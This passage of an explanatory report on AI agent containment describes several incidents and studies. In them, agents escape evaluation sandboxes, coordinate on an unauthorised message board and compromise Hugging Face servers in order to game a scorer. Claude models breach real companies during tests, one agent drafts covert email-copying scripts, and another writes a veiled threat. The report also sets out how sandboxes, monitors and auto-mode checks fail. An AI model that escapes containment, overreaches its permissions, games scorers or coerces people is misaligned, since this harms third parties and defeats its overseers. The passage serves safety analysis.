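- A list of approved recipients would have stopped Alex from writing to a newspaper, but not to the executive, who was a colleague.
- Two separate agents, one that reads private mail and one that sends messages, would have made this threat much harder. They would also have been poor at answering mail.
- Approval of every message by a person could have caught the threat, until approval fatigue set in.

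An automated check would have had to detect the veiled threat. The default rules in auto mode fall into four groups: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. None of them specifically covers threatening people, which is understandable in a programming tool. The classifier might still block a threat because the user never authorised it.

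Programming agents have the same problem with data. According to Anthropic's documentation, any sandbox that allows outgoing connections can still leak whatever the agent can read. The user's instructions and the files Claude reads also go to the model's provider, with or without a sandbox.

Agents can also use a permitted channel for something its designers never considered. In May 2026, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another in a service that supplied them with software. OpenAI had given them credentials for that service, and at first they could exchange messages without exploiting any flaw.

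### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Two months later, a successor to that message board was central to the most serious incident of this kind that any laboratory had yet reported. OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of several models in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out and compromised parts of the company's own research systems and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

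Two outside organisations, the evaluator METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on an unreleased research model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

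According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Outside Hugging Face, they broke into a test application belonging to a customer of another cloud company and used a third party's account for storage. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or its products.

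#### The fault in containment

OpenAI had cut the sandboxes off from the internet and, as a safer substitute, connected them to a shared service for installing software. That service had some internet access of its own, and the agents got out through it by exploiting previously unknown flaws. They also used it to make contact with each other. Many of the workloads shared one credential for the service, contrary to the principle of least privilege.

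OpenAI had several chances to discover this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The table draws on OpenAI's own accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the board's significance |
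| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 4–5 | Agent activity made the shared service fail | Staff took it offline, revoked access and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an unknown attacker | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
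| July 19–20 | A security tool raised an alert about OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the evaluations and linked them to Hugging Face |

OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own agents nine days after it began. By then, Hugging Face had already shut the agents out, on July 13. The activity had fallen sharply on July 12, when many agents stopped running at the same time for reasons that METR could not determine.

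Removing the agents' access was also difficult. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

OpenAI had run these tests without many of the safeguards in its products, to measure the models' full ability. Its monitors of models' written reasoning were not running on the tests either. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate probably overstates what OpenAI could have achieved at the time, because its researchers had since used what they learned from the incident to improve the monitoring.

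#### The agents' choice

The agents knew they were in an evaluation and that Hugging Face was not part of it. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only one specified weakness in an assigned target. METR found that they realised the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined in the attack because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

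Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

The two investigations differ somewhat on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for ready-made solutions, whereas METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Both are forms of reward hacking. Most of the agents already had the correct answers but expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

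Some agents hesitated. One reasoned that its task did not cover real outside systems and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent resumed as if it had been properly authorised. Others called the attack clearly unethical and left. A few took destructive action themselves to stop the transfer of private data.

The 700 agents that joined the attack were more than half of the 1,200 on the board, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and most never used the board. If there were at least 20,000, fewer than 4% joined the attack. Among the 533 agents that were active on the board and had been there for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. Contact with the group therefore seems to have made agents much more likely to join, although the agents that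 found the board did so by looking for a way to cheat, and may already have been the most willing to attack.

OpenAI later tested how much the missing safeguards had mattered. Adding the instructions and surrounding software from its products could reduce the model's tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. The result is preliminary and comes from the same hacking test, so it may not apply to other kinds of work.

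The three outside investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and relied on AI agents to read much of the material. They did not assess the extent of the breach or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The evidence on those points comes mainly from OpenAI, which had the security company CrowdStrike check its key findings.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. These are the three cases mentioned earlier, found among roughly 141,000 runs.

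The containment failure was much simpler than the one at OpenAI. Somebody had misconfigured the test environments, so Claude could reach the internet from exercises that were supposed to be isolated and fictional.

Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Claude mistook the real systems it found for legitimate parts of the exercise.

That explanation may not cover everything the agents did. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three models involved in the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model, each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. An agent that stops at that point has made an honest mistake, but one that recognises the evidence and carries on has made a choice that ethical training should have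 prevented.

The earliest incident took place in April, but Anthropic did not discover it until late July. Staff identified all three cases within a day of starting the search, so the delay came mostly from nobody having looked. Anthropic told the organisations on July 27. Two of the three had not noticed the intrusions, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026), so developers can't count on victims to tell them when containment has failed.

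By contrast, an alert revealed the attempted breach in the UK AI Security Institute's misconfigured test. Anthropic had kept records of its runs, but somebody had to read them to find a breach.

### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI first blocked the hacking evaluation, removed the shared software service from the affected research environment and restricted access to the unreleased model that had led the attack. By July 25, it had stopped all training and use of that model.

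OpenAI then began to rebuild its research systems on the assumption that agents will sometimes break through a boundary. Under the new design, high-risk code runs in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine and the surrounding servers have independent network controls. OpenAI also prohibits high-risk work from reaching the internet through another service. Work that needs web content can use only a restricted service with stored copies of it.

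How much the second set of controls helps depends on how independent it is of the first. If each set fails in 1% of attempts and the failures are unrelated, both fail in 0.01% of attempts. But if both rely on the same service, one flaw in that service can defeat them both, and the combined failure rate could be close to 1%.

OpenAI also requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For its Astra models, the requirement covers all tool use. Severe alerts go to staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

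The new rule makes stopping the default when staff are unsure, which may matter more than the monitoring itself. In June, a security tool detected the agents, and staff correctly traced the activity to an evaluation but let it continue. OpenAI is also working on systems that would end an evaluation if nobody responds.

OpenAI is also expanding the training that rewards models for recognising when a task is broken or impossible, and then asking for clarification or stopping. It is building exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stay within their permissions when they find exposed credentials.

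While it made these changes, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26.

Anthropic suspended all its hacking evaluations on July 23, the day it found signs of internet access. An outside partner was involved, but Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also lists a temporary halt in training, stronger security procedures and organisational changes. That entry is weaker evidence than the company's own disclosure because it is a machine-written summary.

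Outside the laboratories, people are approving fewer of their agents' actions individually. Auto mode became the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers on August 14. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps on those plans would follow the next week. The study of approval fatigue supports this change for routine work, since its testers missed most of the dangerous commands. The change also makes protection depend more on a model's judgement of what the user has authorised.

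OpenAI's new monitoring likewise relies on models to look for signs of misconduct in what other models write and do. OpenAI is also adding server and network sensors that can detect a breach even when the agent's reasoning gives no sign of one.

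## Tests of trained agents in deliberately weakened sandboxes

The sandboxes that failed in 2026 had flaws that their owners had overlooked. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), Anthropic researcher Darya Kaviani told Wired that models will keep getting better at finding unknown flaws, so it increasingly matters whether they resist the temptation to use them. Anthropic had already seen Claude models "helpfully" leave a sandbox while pursuing a task.

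*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Siren, a honeypot evaluation that Anthropic built to study this choice and published on November 24. The researchers give a model routine work in a sandbox they have deliberately weakened, and leave something just outside it that would help the model finish.

### The four parts of a scenario

Each scenario consists of a sandbox, a task, a bait and a temptation. The 26 sandboxes use five kinds of isolation, from light separation between programs to complete virtual machines. Each sandbox has a flaw that Anthropic chose because it is easy to find. If the flaws were well hidden, a weaker model might stay inside only because it never found the way out, and the test would measure its hacking skill instead of whether it chooses to escape.

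The tasks are ordinary system maintenance. Some cannot be finished inside the sandbox, so an agent that stays there fails them. The bait is an important file, a login credential or a fake internet service.

The temptation is text that urges the agent to search thoroughly, stresses how much is at stake or adds urgency, but never permits it to leave the sandbox. Claude wrote and tested these texts, and AI judges discarded any that were unrealistic or gave such permission. Without this check, an agent that left might have been following instructions.

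Anthropic combined these parts into more than 1,700 scenarios, an average of about 65 per sandbox. All of them run inside a second sandbox, which the company hardened and disconnected from the internet. An agent that leaves the weakened sandbox therefore reaches only what the researchers put in the second one.

The six models in the study were Claude Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5. Anthropic ran them without the safeguards in its products so that the results would reflect the models' own behaviour.

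### Looking outside, using the bait and misusing it

Siren measures three behaviors. Reaching outside means the agent looked at, accessed or tried to access something beyond the sandbox. Use means the agent used the bait. Misaligned use means it used the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario permits.

Suppose an agent is asked to find out why a nightly backup failed and is urged to look everywhere for the cause. If it opens a folder outside the sandbox, that counts as reaching outside. If it finds an error log there and bases its diagnosis on it, that counts as using the bait, though the instructions arguably allow it. If it finds an administrator's password and logs in with it to restart the backup, that counts as misaligned use, because nothing in the task suggests that it may act as the administrator.

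Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but misaligned use occurred in only 0.6% to 1.6%. The rate of misaligned use was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. If each model ran each scenario once, there were 10 to 27 cases for each of the first four models and about 440 for Mythos 5, a difference far too large to be due to chance. When one of those four models reached outside the sandbox, misaligned use followed only about 2% to 8% of the time.

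Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case of misuse, in which the agent read a credential outside the sandbox and used it to run a command, convinced that its task allowed this. The researchers interpret this as the model putting its task ahead of security. Such an agent misjudges its own authority in favor of finishing the job, rather than knowingly defying a rule. The models in *It's Just a Small Weapon* similarly reasoned that their rules did not apply.

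Several press reports confuse the measures. The Russian article *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) gives 0.6% to 1.6% as the rate at which recent models tried to escape. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic Siren* gives the same range as the rate at which the 5.5 models left the sandbox, and concludes that the problem has practically disappeared. The rate of reaching outside was at least 13 times higher. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*, overstates the escape rate, because the 32% includes looks and failed attempts. IT之家's *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* distinguishes the measures and warns that the low figures are not escape rates.

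Reaching outside is the more ambiguous measure, partly because the temptations encouraged it. Anthropic compared the original scenarios with versions that left out the deadlines and stated costs, the language about searching and permissions, or all the tempting text. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説*, the language about searching widely and thoroughly may have prompted models to look outside. An agent that takes such an instruction literally may have good values, but its behavior is still a security problem because a single look can expose a secret.

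### How much of the fall training explains

Anthropic had given its newer models extra training against crossing boundaries, adding examples of good conduct to the supervised fine-tuning data and using special scenarios in reinforcement learning. Oscar O'Rahilly told Wired that this could be a main reason for the improvement, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). But Infobae reports that Anthropic credits the training with only part of the improvement and says it is not enough to explain Mythos 5.2's result.

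Within the Mythos line, misaligned use fell by about 13 percentage points from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, and by at least another 11 from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2. Clubic adds that Mythos 5.2 used the outside resources less as reinforcement learning went on. This narrows down when the change happened but not which tasks caused it, because a model practises many kinds of tasks at that stage. For example, a model that had learned to say when it couldn't complete a programming task might also leave alone a credential it happened to find, even if none of its training involved sandboxes.

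Greater intelligence is another possible cause, but the results offer little support for it. O'Rahilly notes that models can reason about whether to give in to a temptation, and ETV Bharat suggests that smarter models may therefore be safer. However, Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's line of smaller models, is also in the low group. The UK AI Security Institute similarly found no consistent relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheated.

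To measure what the boundary training contributed, Anthropic would have to train a second version of Mythos 5.2 without it. The low rates would also be weaker evidence if the training scenarios closely resembled Siren's, as some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training resembled the blackmail test. This risk could grow, because Anthropic has used Siren as a standard evaluation since Haiku 5.5 and runs it before release to decide which problems to address.

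### Suspicion of a test

In 43% to 67% of scenarios, the recent models said in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Sonnet 5.5 did so most often. The two older models did so in 29% and 36% of scenarios. Anthropic can't tell whether this suspicion made the recent models more careful or whether their training made them both more suspicious and more careful.

Still, the suspicion that models put into words can't account for most of the fall in misaligned use. In the worst case, a model with a misaligned-use rate of 1.6% would have suspected a test in 67% of scenarios and misbehaved only in the other 33%. Its rate in those scenarios would be

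1.6% / 0.33 ≈ 4.8%

If suspicion makes models behave better, Mythos 5's rate when it suspected nothing was at least 25.8%, still more than five times as high.

Suspicion that a model doesn't write down is harder to rule out, because Heidari and colleagues found that what a model writes is a poor guide to whether it recognises a test. But for such suspicion alone to explain a recent model's score of 1.6%, the model would have to recognise about 94% of the scenarios as tests, never misuse the bait in those, and misuse it as often as Mythos 5 in the rest.

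The same calculation is much less reassuring for reaching outside. A model that reached outside in 21% of all scenarios and suspected a test in 67% could have reached outside in as many as 64% of the scenarios where it did not suspect one.

An agent that suspects it is being tested may also be less careful. O'Rahilly said that in other Anthropic experiments, Claude sometimes respected limits better when it believed the situation was real, according to *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты*. This may be because an agent that believes it is in an exercise assumes that everything it can reach is part of the exercise, as Claude reportedly did when it broke into real companies' systems. In the blackmail test, however, Claude Opus 4 behaved far worse when it said the situation was real.

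### Why stated rules help some models more

Anthropic's simplest remedy was to add a description of the sandbox and six rules to the instructions that a model receives before it starts work. Among other things, the rules prohibited the agent from reading the host computer's files outside its workspace, using credentials unrelated to the task, and sending data to unapproved destinations. If the task required access that the agent didn't have, the agent had to stop and report this.

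With these instructions, models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. The recent models still did so in at most about 2% of scenarios, and Mythos 5 did so in nearly a quarter.

These figures also indicate how Mythos 5 behaved without the rules. Let r be its original rate of reaching outside. If the rules cut every model's rate by at least 68%, no more than 0.32r remained, so

0.32r ≥ 24%, and therefore r ≥ 75%

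Without the rules, Mythos 5 must have reached outside in at least about three-quarters of the scenarios. The rules therefore lowered its rate by at least about 50 percentage points, more than they could have lowered any recent model's rate. Even with the rules, it behaved far worse than those models.

A likely explanation is that rules correct a misunderstanding but do not change a model's priorities. An agent may leave the sandbox because it thinks the task allows it to. If it cares about limits, it will stay inside once the instructions make clear that leaving is forbidden. But an agent that puts finishing the task first has no new reason to stop.

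The rates fit this explanation surprisingly well. Mythos 5's rate of reaching outside with the rules, nearly a quarter, is close to its 25.8% rate of misaligned use without them. For the recent models, the corresponding rates are about 2% or less and 0.6% to 1.6%. The rules seem to have eliminated roughly the cases that a reasonable person might have excused. But only the totals are known to be similar, and researchers would have to compare individual scenarios to establish that the cases remaining under the rules are the same ones that counted as misaligned without them.

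Stated rules depend on both containment and training. They describe the containment the developers intended, including restrictions the real sandbox fails to enforce, but only the model's disposition makes it comply. Such rules give developers much less protection with a model like Mythos 5 than with Mythos 5.2.

### Reporting tools, auto mode and the combined result

Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting flaws to the people who run the sandbox. This lowered the rate of reaching outside by 7 to 33 percentage points. The 33-point drop must be from Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1, because the recent models all started at 32% or lower. The researchers then added a second tool that let a model see whether another model had already reported the flaw. With both tools, the recent models reached outside in 1.1% to 10% of scenarios.

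The tool gives an agent a legitimate way to act on what it has noticed. In Gomez's experiment, a similar channel for escalating concerns sharply reduced blackmail. The tool can also improve the sandbox. If an agent reports a flaw and staff repair it, every later agent is better contained, including any with worse values. Developers get this benefit only from agents that can find flaws and are inclined to report them.

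In auto mode, another model checks the agent's commands before they run, so this safeguard does not rely on the agent's cooperation. Cross reports that auto mode blocked 96% to 100% of the cases of misaligned use when Anthropic replayed them offline. A replay cannot show what an agent would have tried after being blocked. Anthropic also used Siren to tune auto mode, so these results may overstate how well it works. In the company's earlier tests on real cases of overstepping, auto mode missed a larger share.

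The table combines figures from Clubic, IT之家 and Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Bets On AI Agents, But Anthropic Tests How Rogue They*.

| What Anthropic added | Recent models reaching outside | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21–32% | Misaligned use in 25.8% |
| Description of the sandbox and six rules | About 2% or less | Reached outside in nearly 25% |
| Both reporting tools | 1.1–10% | – |
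| Rules, reporting tools and auto mode | At most 3.7%, counting only commands that ran | Misaligned use in 0.1% |

With everything combined, the other five models had no misaligned use. If each ran about 1,700 scenarios, the 95% upper bound on its rate of misaligned use is about 0.2% for scenarios like these. The recent models had little misaligned use to eliminate, so the result for Mythos 5 is more instructive. With rules alone, it reached outside the sandbox in nearly a quarter of scenarios, and the reporting tools and auto mode evidently stopped nearly all the misuse that could have followed. A model with a poor disposition can therefore score very well when other safeguards surround it, and its score is weak evidence of how it would behave if one of them failed.

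With the combination, two of the models completed about 9% fewer tasks. Some of that drop may not be a real loss, because some of Siren's tasks required leaving the sandbox.

Anthropic does not offer this as a replacement for a sound sandbox. IT之家 reports that the company warns developers that they must still configure their sandboxes correctly and fix known flaws. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic also tells customers who run managed agents, in its documentation, that the model's behaviour is not a security control.

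### From Siren to ordinary use

Anthropic has written that the importance of a striking audit result depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in deployment and whether the model behaves in the test as it would outside it. For Siren, the doubts about whether the models suspected they were being tested bear on the second condition. The first condition is the main reason Siren's rates do not estimate how often agents misbehave in practice.

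An agent can misuse something outside its sandbox only if the sandbox has a flaw that it can find and if there is something useful beyond it. Let s be the share of ordinary sessions in which both are true, and m the rate of misaligned use in those sessions. The overall rate is then

s × m

Siren estimates something like m, and its designers always included a flaw and a bait. If s were 1 in 1,000 and m were 1.6%, a product with a million sessions a day would have 16 cases a day. These values are only an illustration, since nobody has measured s, and m would also change with the safeguards and the strength of the temptation.

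Anthropic's own records suggest that s is not zero. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of the company's internal evaluations. Among those run inside its own sandbox tooling, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking the sandbox boundary to reach outside resources it was not supposed to reach. It did find that models had made use of misconfigured sandboxes, although none of these cases compromised a system outside the sandbox.

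Anthropic also considers the misconduct in its three hacking incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Siren gives some reason for caution, because Mythos 5, one of the models involved in those incidents, misused what it found in a quarter of scenarios whose tasks were routine maintenance. Anthropic's other argument is that its products have safeguards the incidents lacked. Siren's combined result supports this, at least for flaws as simple as those in the test.

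All of this evidence comes from one developer. Anthropic trained the models, built the sandboxes, used Claude to write the temptations, and defined the difference between use and misaligned use, on which the main result depends. Outside researchers could ask people to label the borderline cases without telling them which model produced each one. They could also build new sandboxes to make the tests more varied, since the 1,700 scenarios are based on only 26.

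Anthropic tested only its own models, so it is also unclear whether a rate of about 1% is unusual. An outside team could find out by running the same scenarios on models from several developers, and would have less reason to prefer one answer. Baines and colleagues' check of Model Spec Midtraining shows what such work can add, since it confirmed the benefit for one model but found little for another.

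## Comparing and combining training and containment

Anthropic got its best results on Siren by combining rules, reporting tools and an automated check, so the totals don't show what training or containment would achieve alone. A simple model, using only invented numbers, can separate their effects.

Suppose that a firm gives an agent 10,000 tasks, and the agent attempts something harmful in 2% of them, or 200. In 30% of these attempts it misuses a permitted channel, as Alex misused email, and the sandbox can't stop it. That makes 60 harms. The sandbox lets through 5% of the other 140 attempts, which adds 7, for a total of 67. In general,

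harms = N × a × (c + (1 − c) × e)

where N is the number of tasks, a is the attempt rate, c is the share of attempts that use permitted channels, and e is the share of the remaining attempts that get past the sandbox.

| Harms in 10,000 tasks | Attempts in 2% of tasks | Attempts in 0.2% of tasks | Attempts in every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No containment | 200 | 20 | 10,000 |
| Sandbox that lets 5% through | 67 | 6.7 | 3,350 |
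| Perfect sandbox | 60 | 6 | 3,000 |

Perfecting the sandbox only reduces the harms from 67 to 60, whereas training that cuts the attempt rate to a tenth reduces them to 6.7. The last column shows the harms if the disposition fails everywhere, perhaps because of a bad training update. The leaky sandbox then allows 3,000 + 350 = 3,350 harms, compared with 10,000 without it. Good training therefore reduces everyday harm more than containment does, but containment is most useful when training has failed.

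Most of the harm in this model comes through permitted channels, as some does in practice. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, describes a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet without escaping the sandbox. Their access let them do more than the institute intended.

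A firm can narrow these channels by tightening permissions. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes what an agent can reach from what it may do there. In one case it discusses, rules limited which part of a gym's booking system an agent could call, but not whose reservations it could act on. If tighter permissions cut the share of attempts that were permitted from 30% to 10%, the model's total would fall from 67 to 29, a much larger improvement than a perfect sandbox would bring.

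The model also counts every harm equally. If each escape did 100 times as much damage as the misuse of a permitted channel, the original total would be 60 + 700 = 760 units of damage. A perfect sandbox would lower it to 60 and the better training to 76, so the sandbox would now be slightly more effective.

### When both safeguards fail together

So far, the attempt rate and the sandbox's failure rate have been unrelated in the model. Suppose instead that 9,000 of the tasks are easy, and that the agent attempts harm in 1% of them and never gets past the sandbox. The other 1,000 are very hard. The agent attempts harm in 11% of those and searches so persistently that half of its attempts against the sandbox succeed. Across all tasks, the average rates are still 2% and 5%, but about 39 attempts now get past the sandbox instead of 7, and the total rises from 67 to about 99.

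The reason is that

average of (a × e) = average a × average e + covariance of a and e

where the covariance measures how far the two rates rise and fall together. Multiplying the averages gives 0.001, but the true figure here is 0.0055. The attack on Hugging Face followed a similar pattern, because the unsolved tasks gave agents both a reason to cheat and a reason to keep looking for a way out.

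A more capable agent can make both rates worse. It may be given longer tasks with more temptations and attempt harm in 4% of them, and it may find enough flaws in the sandbox to get half of its attempts through. The extra attempts alone would add 67 harms to the original total, and the weaker sandbox alone would add 63, but both changes together would add 193.

One safeguard can also interfere with the other. In tests by Cartagena and Teixeira, Claude went ahead with a request it had recognised as manipulation because it expected the access controls to determine whether it was allowed. Willison describes the reverse problem in security researcher Johann Rehberger's attack on Claude Code's auto mode. In a few runs, Claude noticed a harmful program running and tried to stop it, but auto mode, which had let the program start, blocked the command.

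### How the two safeguards compare

Containment works against honest mistakes as well as bad choices. In the tests where Claude broke into real companies, it had been told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, according to Anthropic's account, which Willison quotes. He adds that Claude targeted one company because its name matched the fictional name in the exercise. An agent with excellent values could have made the same mistake, and a working network block would have prevented it.

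Training has an advantage within the limits set by containment, because a general disposition against deception can apply to a misleading email, a false invoice or a trick that nobody thought to forbid. That advantage depends on the disposition carrying over to new situations, and the tests with robots and military images show that developers can't assume it will.

Containment is easier to verify than a model's disposition. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a public scheme that divides a sandbox into seven layers, such as files, network and credentials, and grades the strength of each from 0 to 4. A limit that the agent's program can ignore gets a 1, while one that the core of the operating system enforces, and that nobody can undo once it is in place, gets a 3. Developers can't inspect a disposition this way and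 have to estimate it from test runs, which the model may recognise as tests. But an inspection only covers what somebody thinks to examine. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, so a check for one would have found nothing wrong.

As agents become more capable, they find more flaws in sandboxes. Greater capability affects their behaviour less predictably, as the UK AI Security Institute's review of cheating and the Siren results both suggest. People are also tempted to give more capable agents more access. Anthropic argues that once agents can do the work of a whole team, the benefits lost by not deploying them become large enough to strongly favour adoption, provided that products can be made safe.

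Limits on access make an agent less useful when they block legitimate work. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains the compromises in the default settings of Codex, the company's programming agent. Commands can change files only in the project folder, but they can read most of the computer because stricter limits would break many ordinary programming tools. They may therefore be able to read passwords and keys. The default also blocks all network access, which prevents direct uploads but stops the agent from downloading software it needs. Training can also make agents less useful. For example, Lowet and Kurzeja's ethical add-ons made models refuse more harmless requests.

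Containment has a clear advantage against outside attackers, who can keep trying until something works. Suppose a trained model resists 99% of manipulation attempts (again an invented number). An attacker who makes 300 independent attempts then has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A blocked network connection stays blocked however persuasive the attacker is. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats planted instructions as the main threat to programming agents, and its mandatory controls limit network connections, writing files outside the project and changing configuration files.

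Controls that rely on a model's judgement lack this advantage. Rehberger claims that his attack on auto mode works 80% of the time, and he recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox.

Training against manipulation may also have side effects. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI thinks the behaviour might stem from training models to resist planted instructions, but it isn't sure.

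The two safeguards also differ in who can apply them. A firm that rents a closed model can't retrain its values, but it can decide what the model may access. TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, by an executive at the software company Basware, gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that may need to read a supplier's record but doesn't need to change the supplier's bank details. The firm knows this, but the model's developer usually doesn't. Organisations that agents break into can't train or contain the agent, so they have to rely on their own defences.

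### The case for containing first

Security engineers have long assumed that any user or program may misbehave, so they favour least privilege, which means giving each one only the access it needs. Infosecurity Magazine applies this to agents, arguing that what an agent has the authority to do now matters more than how intelligent it is. Unlike ordinary software, which follows steps that a programmer wrote, an agent chooses its own way to reach a goal. Nobody can review all of the agent's steps in advance, so limits on the result matter more.

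On this view, the incidents of 2026 exposed poor engineering more than anything new about AI. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes that an openly available model from 2025 with suitable hacking software could have made the same kind of escape. He thinks the event surprised people only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. Coder's chief executive believes that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome considerably. Vendors have a commercial reason to say this, but the record supports them, since OpenAI's agents shared one credential for a service that connected them to each other and to the internet.

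Developers don't need to understand the model to use this approach, which is its practical advantage. They can fix a flaw in a network now, while researchers still disagree about why training on stories reduces blackmail.

The argument is weaker when its supporters deny that the agents' choices mattered. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the agents merely pursued the objectives they had been given. But METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew it was wrong. Either better containment or better dispositions would probably have prevented the attack. The UK AI Security Institute's agents acted against people outside the exercise without having to escape.

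### The case for training first

Supporters of training point out that all complex software has flaws, and that an agent has to find only one serious flaw that defenders haven't fixed. Even a well-funded company's sandbox can fail. In October 2026, Willison described a flaw that let a link to a shared ChatGPT page expose the private data of anyone who opened it while signed in, even though OpenAI displayed such pages in a sandbox. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) endorses a warning that an ordinary virtual machine can't contain a modern agent skilled at hacking.

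Stronger barriers around the agent would also fail to prevent the 60 harms done through permitted channels. Tighter permissions can reduce that number, but an agent that answers email must still be able to write to people. If the agent's skill keeps growing, a lasting defence has to include a disposition not to misuse the access it has.

An opinion column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, questions whether training can achieve this. It argues that people absorb morality over years in which others watch and judge them, because they want to be thought well of, rather than learning it from a rulebook. An agent doesn't seek anyone's approval, the column argues, so a written constitution can't have the same effect. It suggests giving agents permanent identities and records of their conduct, so that a bad reputation would limit their opportunities.

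That may explain why trained agents still do things most people would recognise as wrong, but it doesn't show that training fails. Kutasov and colleagues considerably reduced harmful behaviour without giving the model anything like a childhood. Learning from peers can also make agents worse, as it seems to have done on OpenAI's message board. A reputation system would help only if the agents and people keeping the records valued good conduct. It would also be more like an outside control than a trained value, because an agent might behave well only while somebody was recording its behaviour.

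### Using both

OpenAI describes its approach to Codex as defence in depth, meaning several safeguards that each catch some of what the others miss. The sandbox limits what commands can access, and training helps the model use that access as the user intended. The company admits that the sandbox alone leaves gaps. For instance, an agent could tamper with software in the project folder, and the user's own programs could later run that software outside the sandbox.

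Qinghua Lu, a member of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, asks for assurance that covers both the AI and the system around it, according to Hindustan Times. The invented model supports this, because training that lowers the attempt rate leaves 20 harms without a sandbox and 6.7 with a leaky one.

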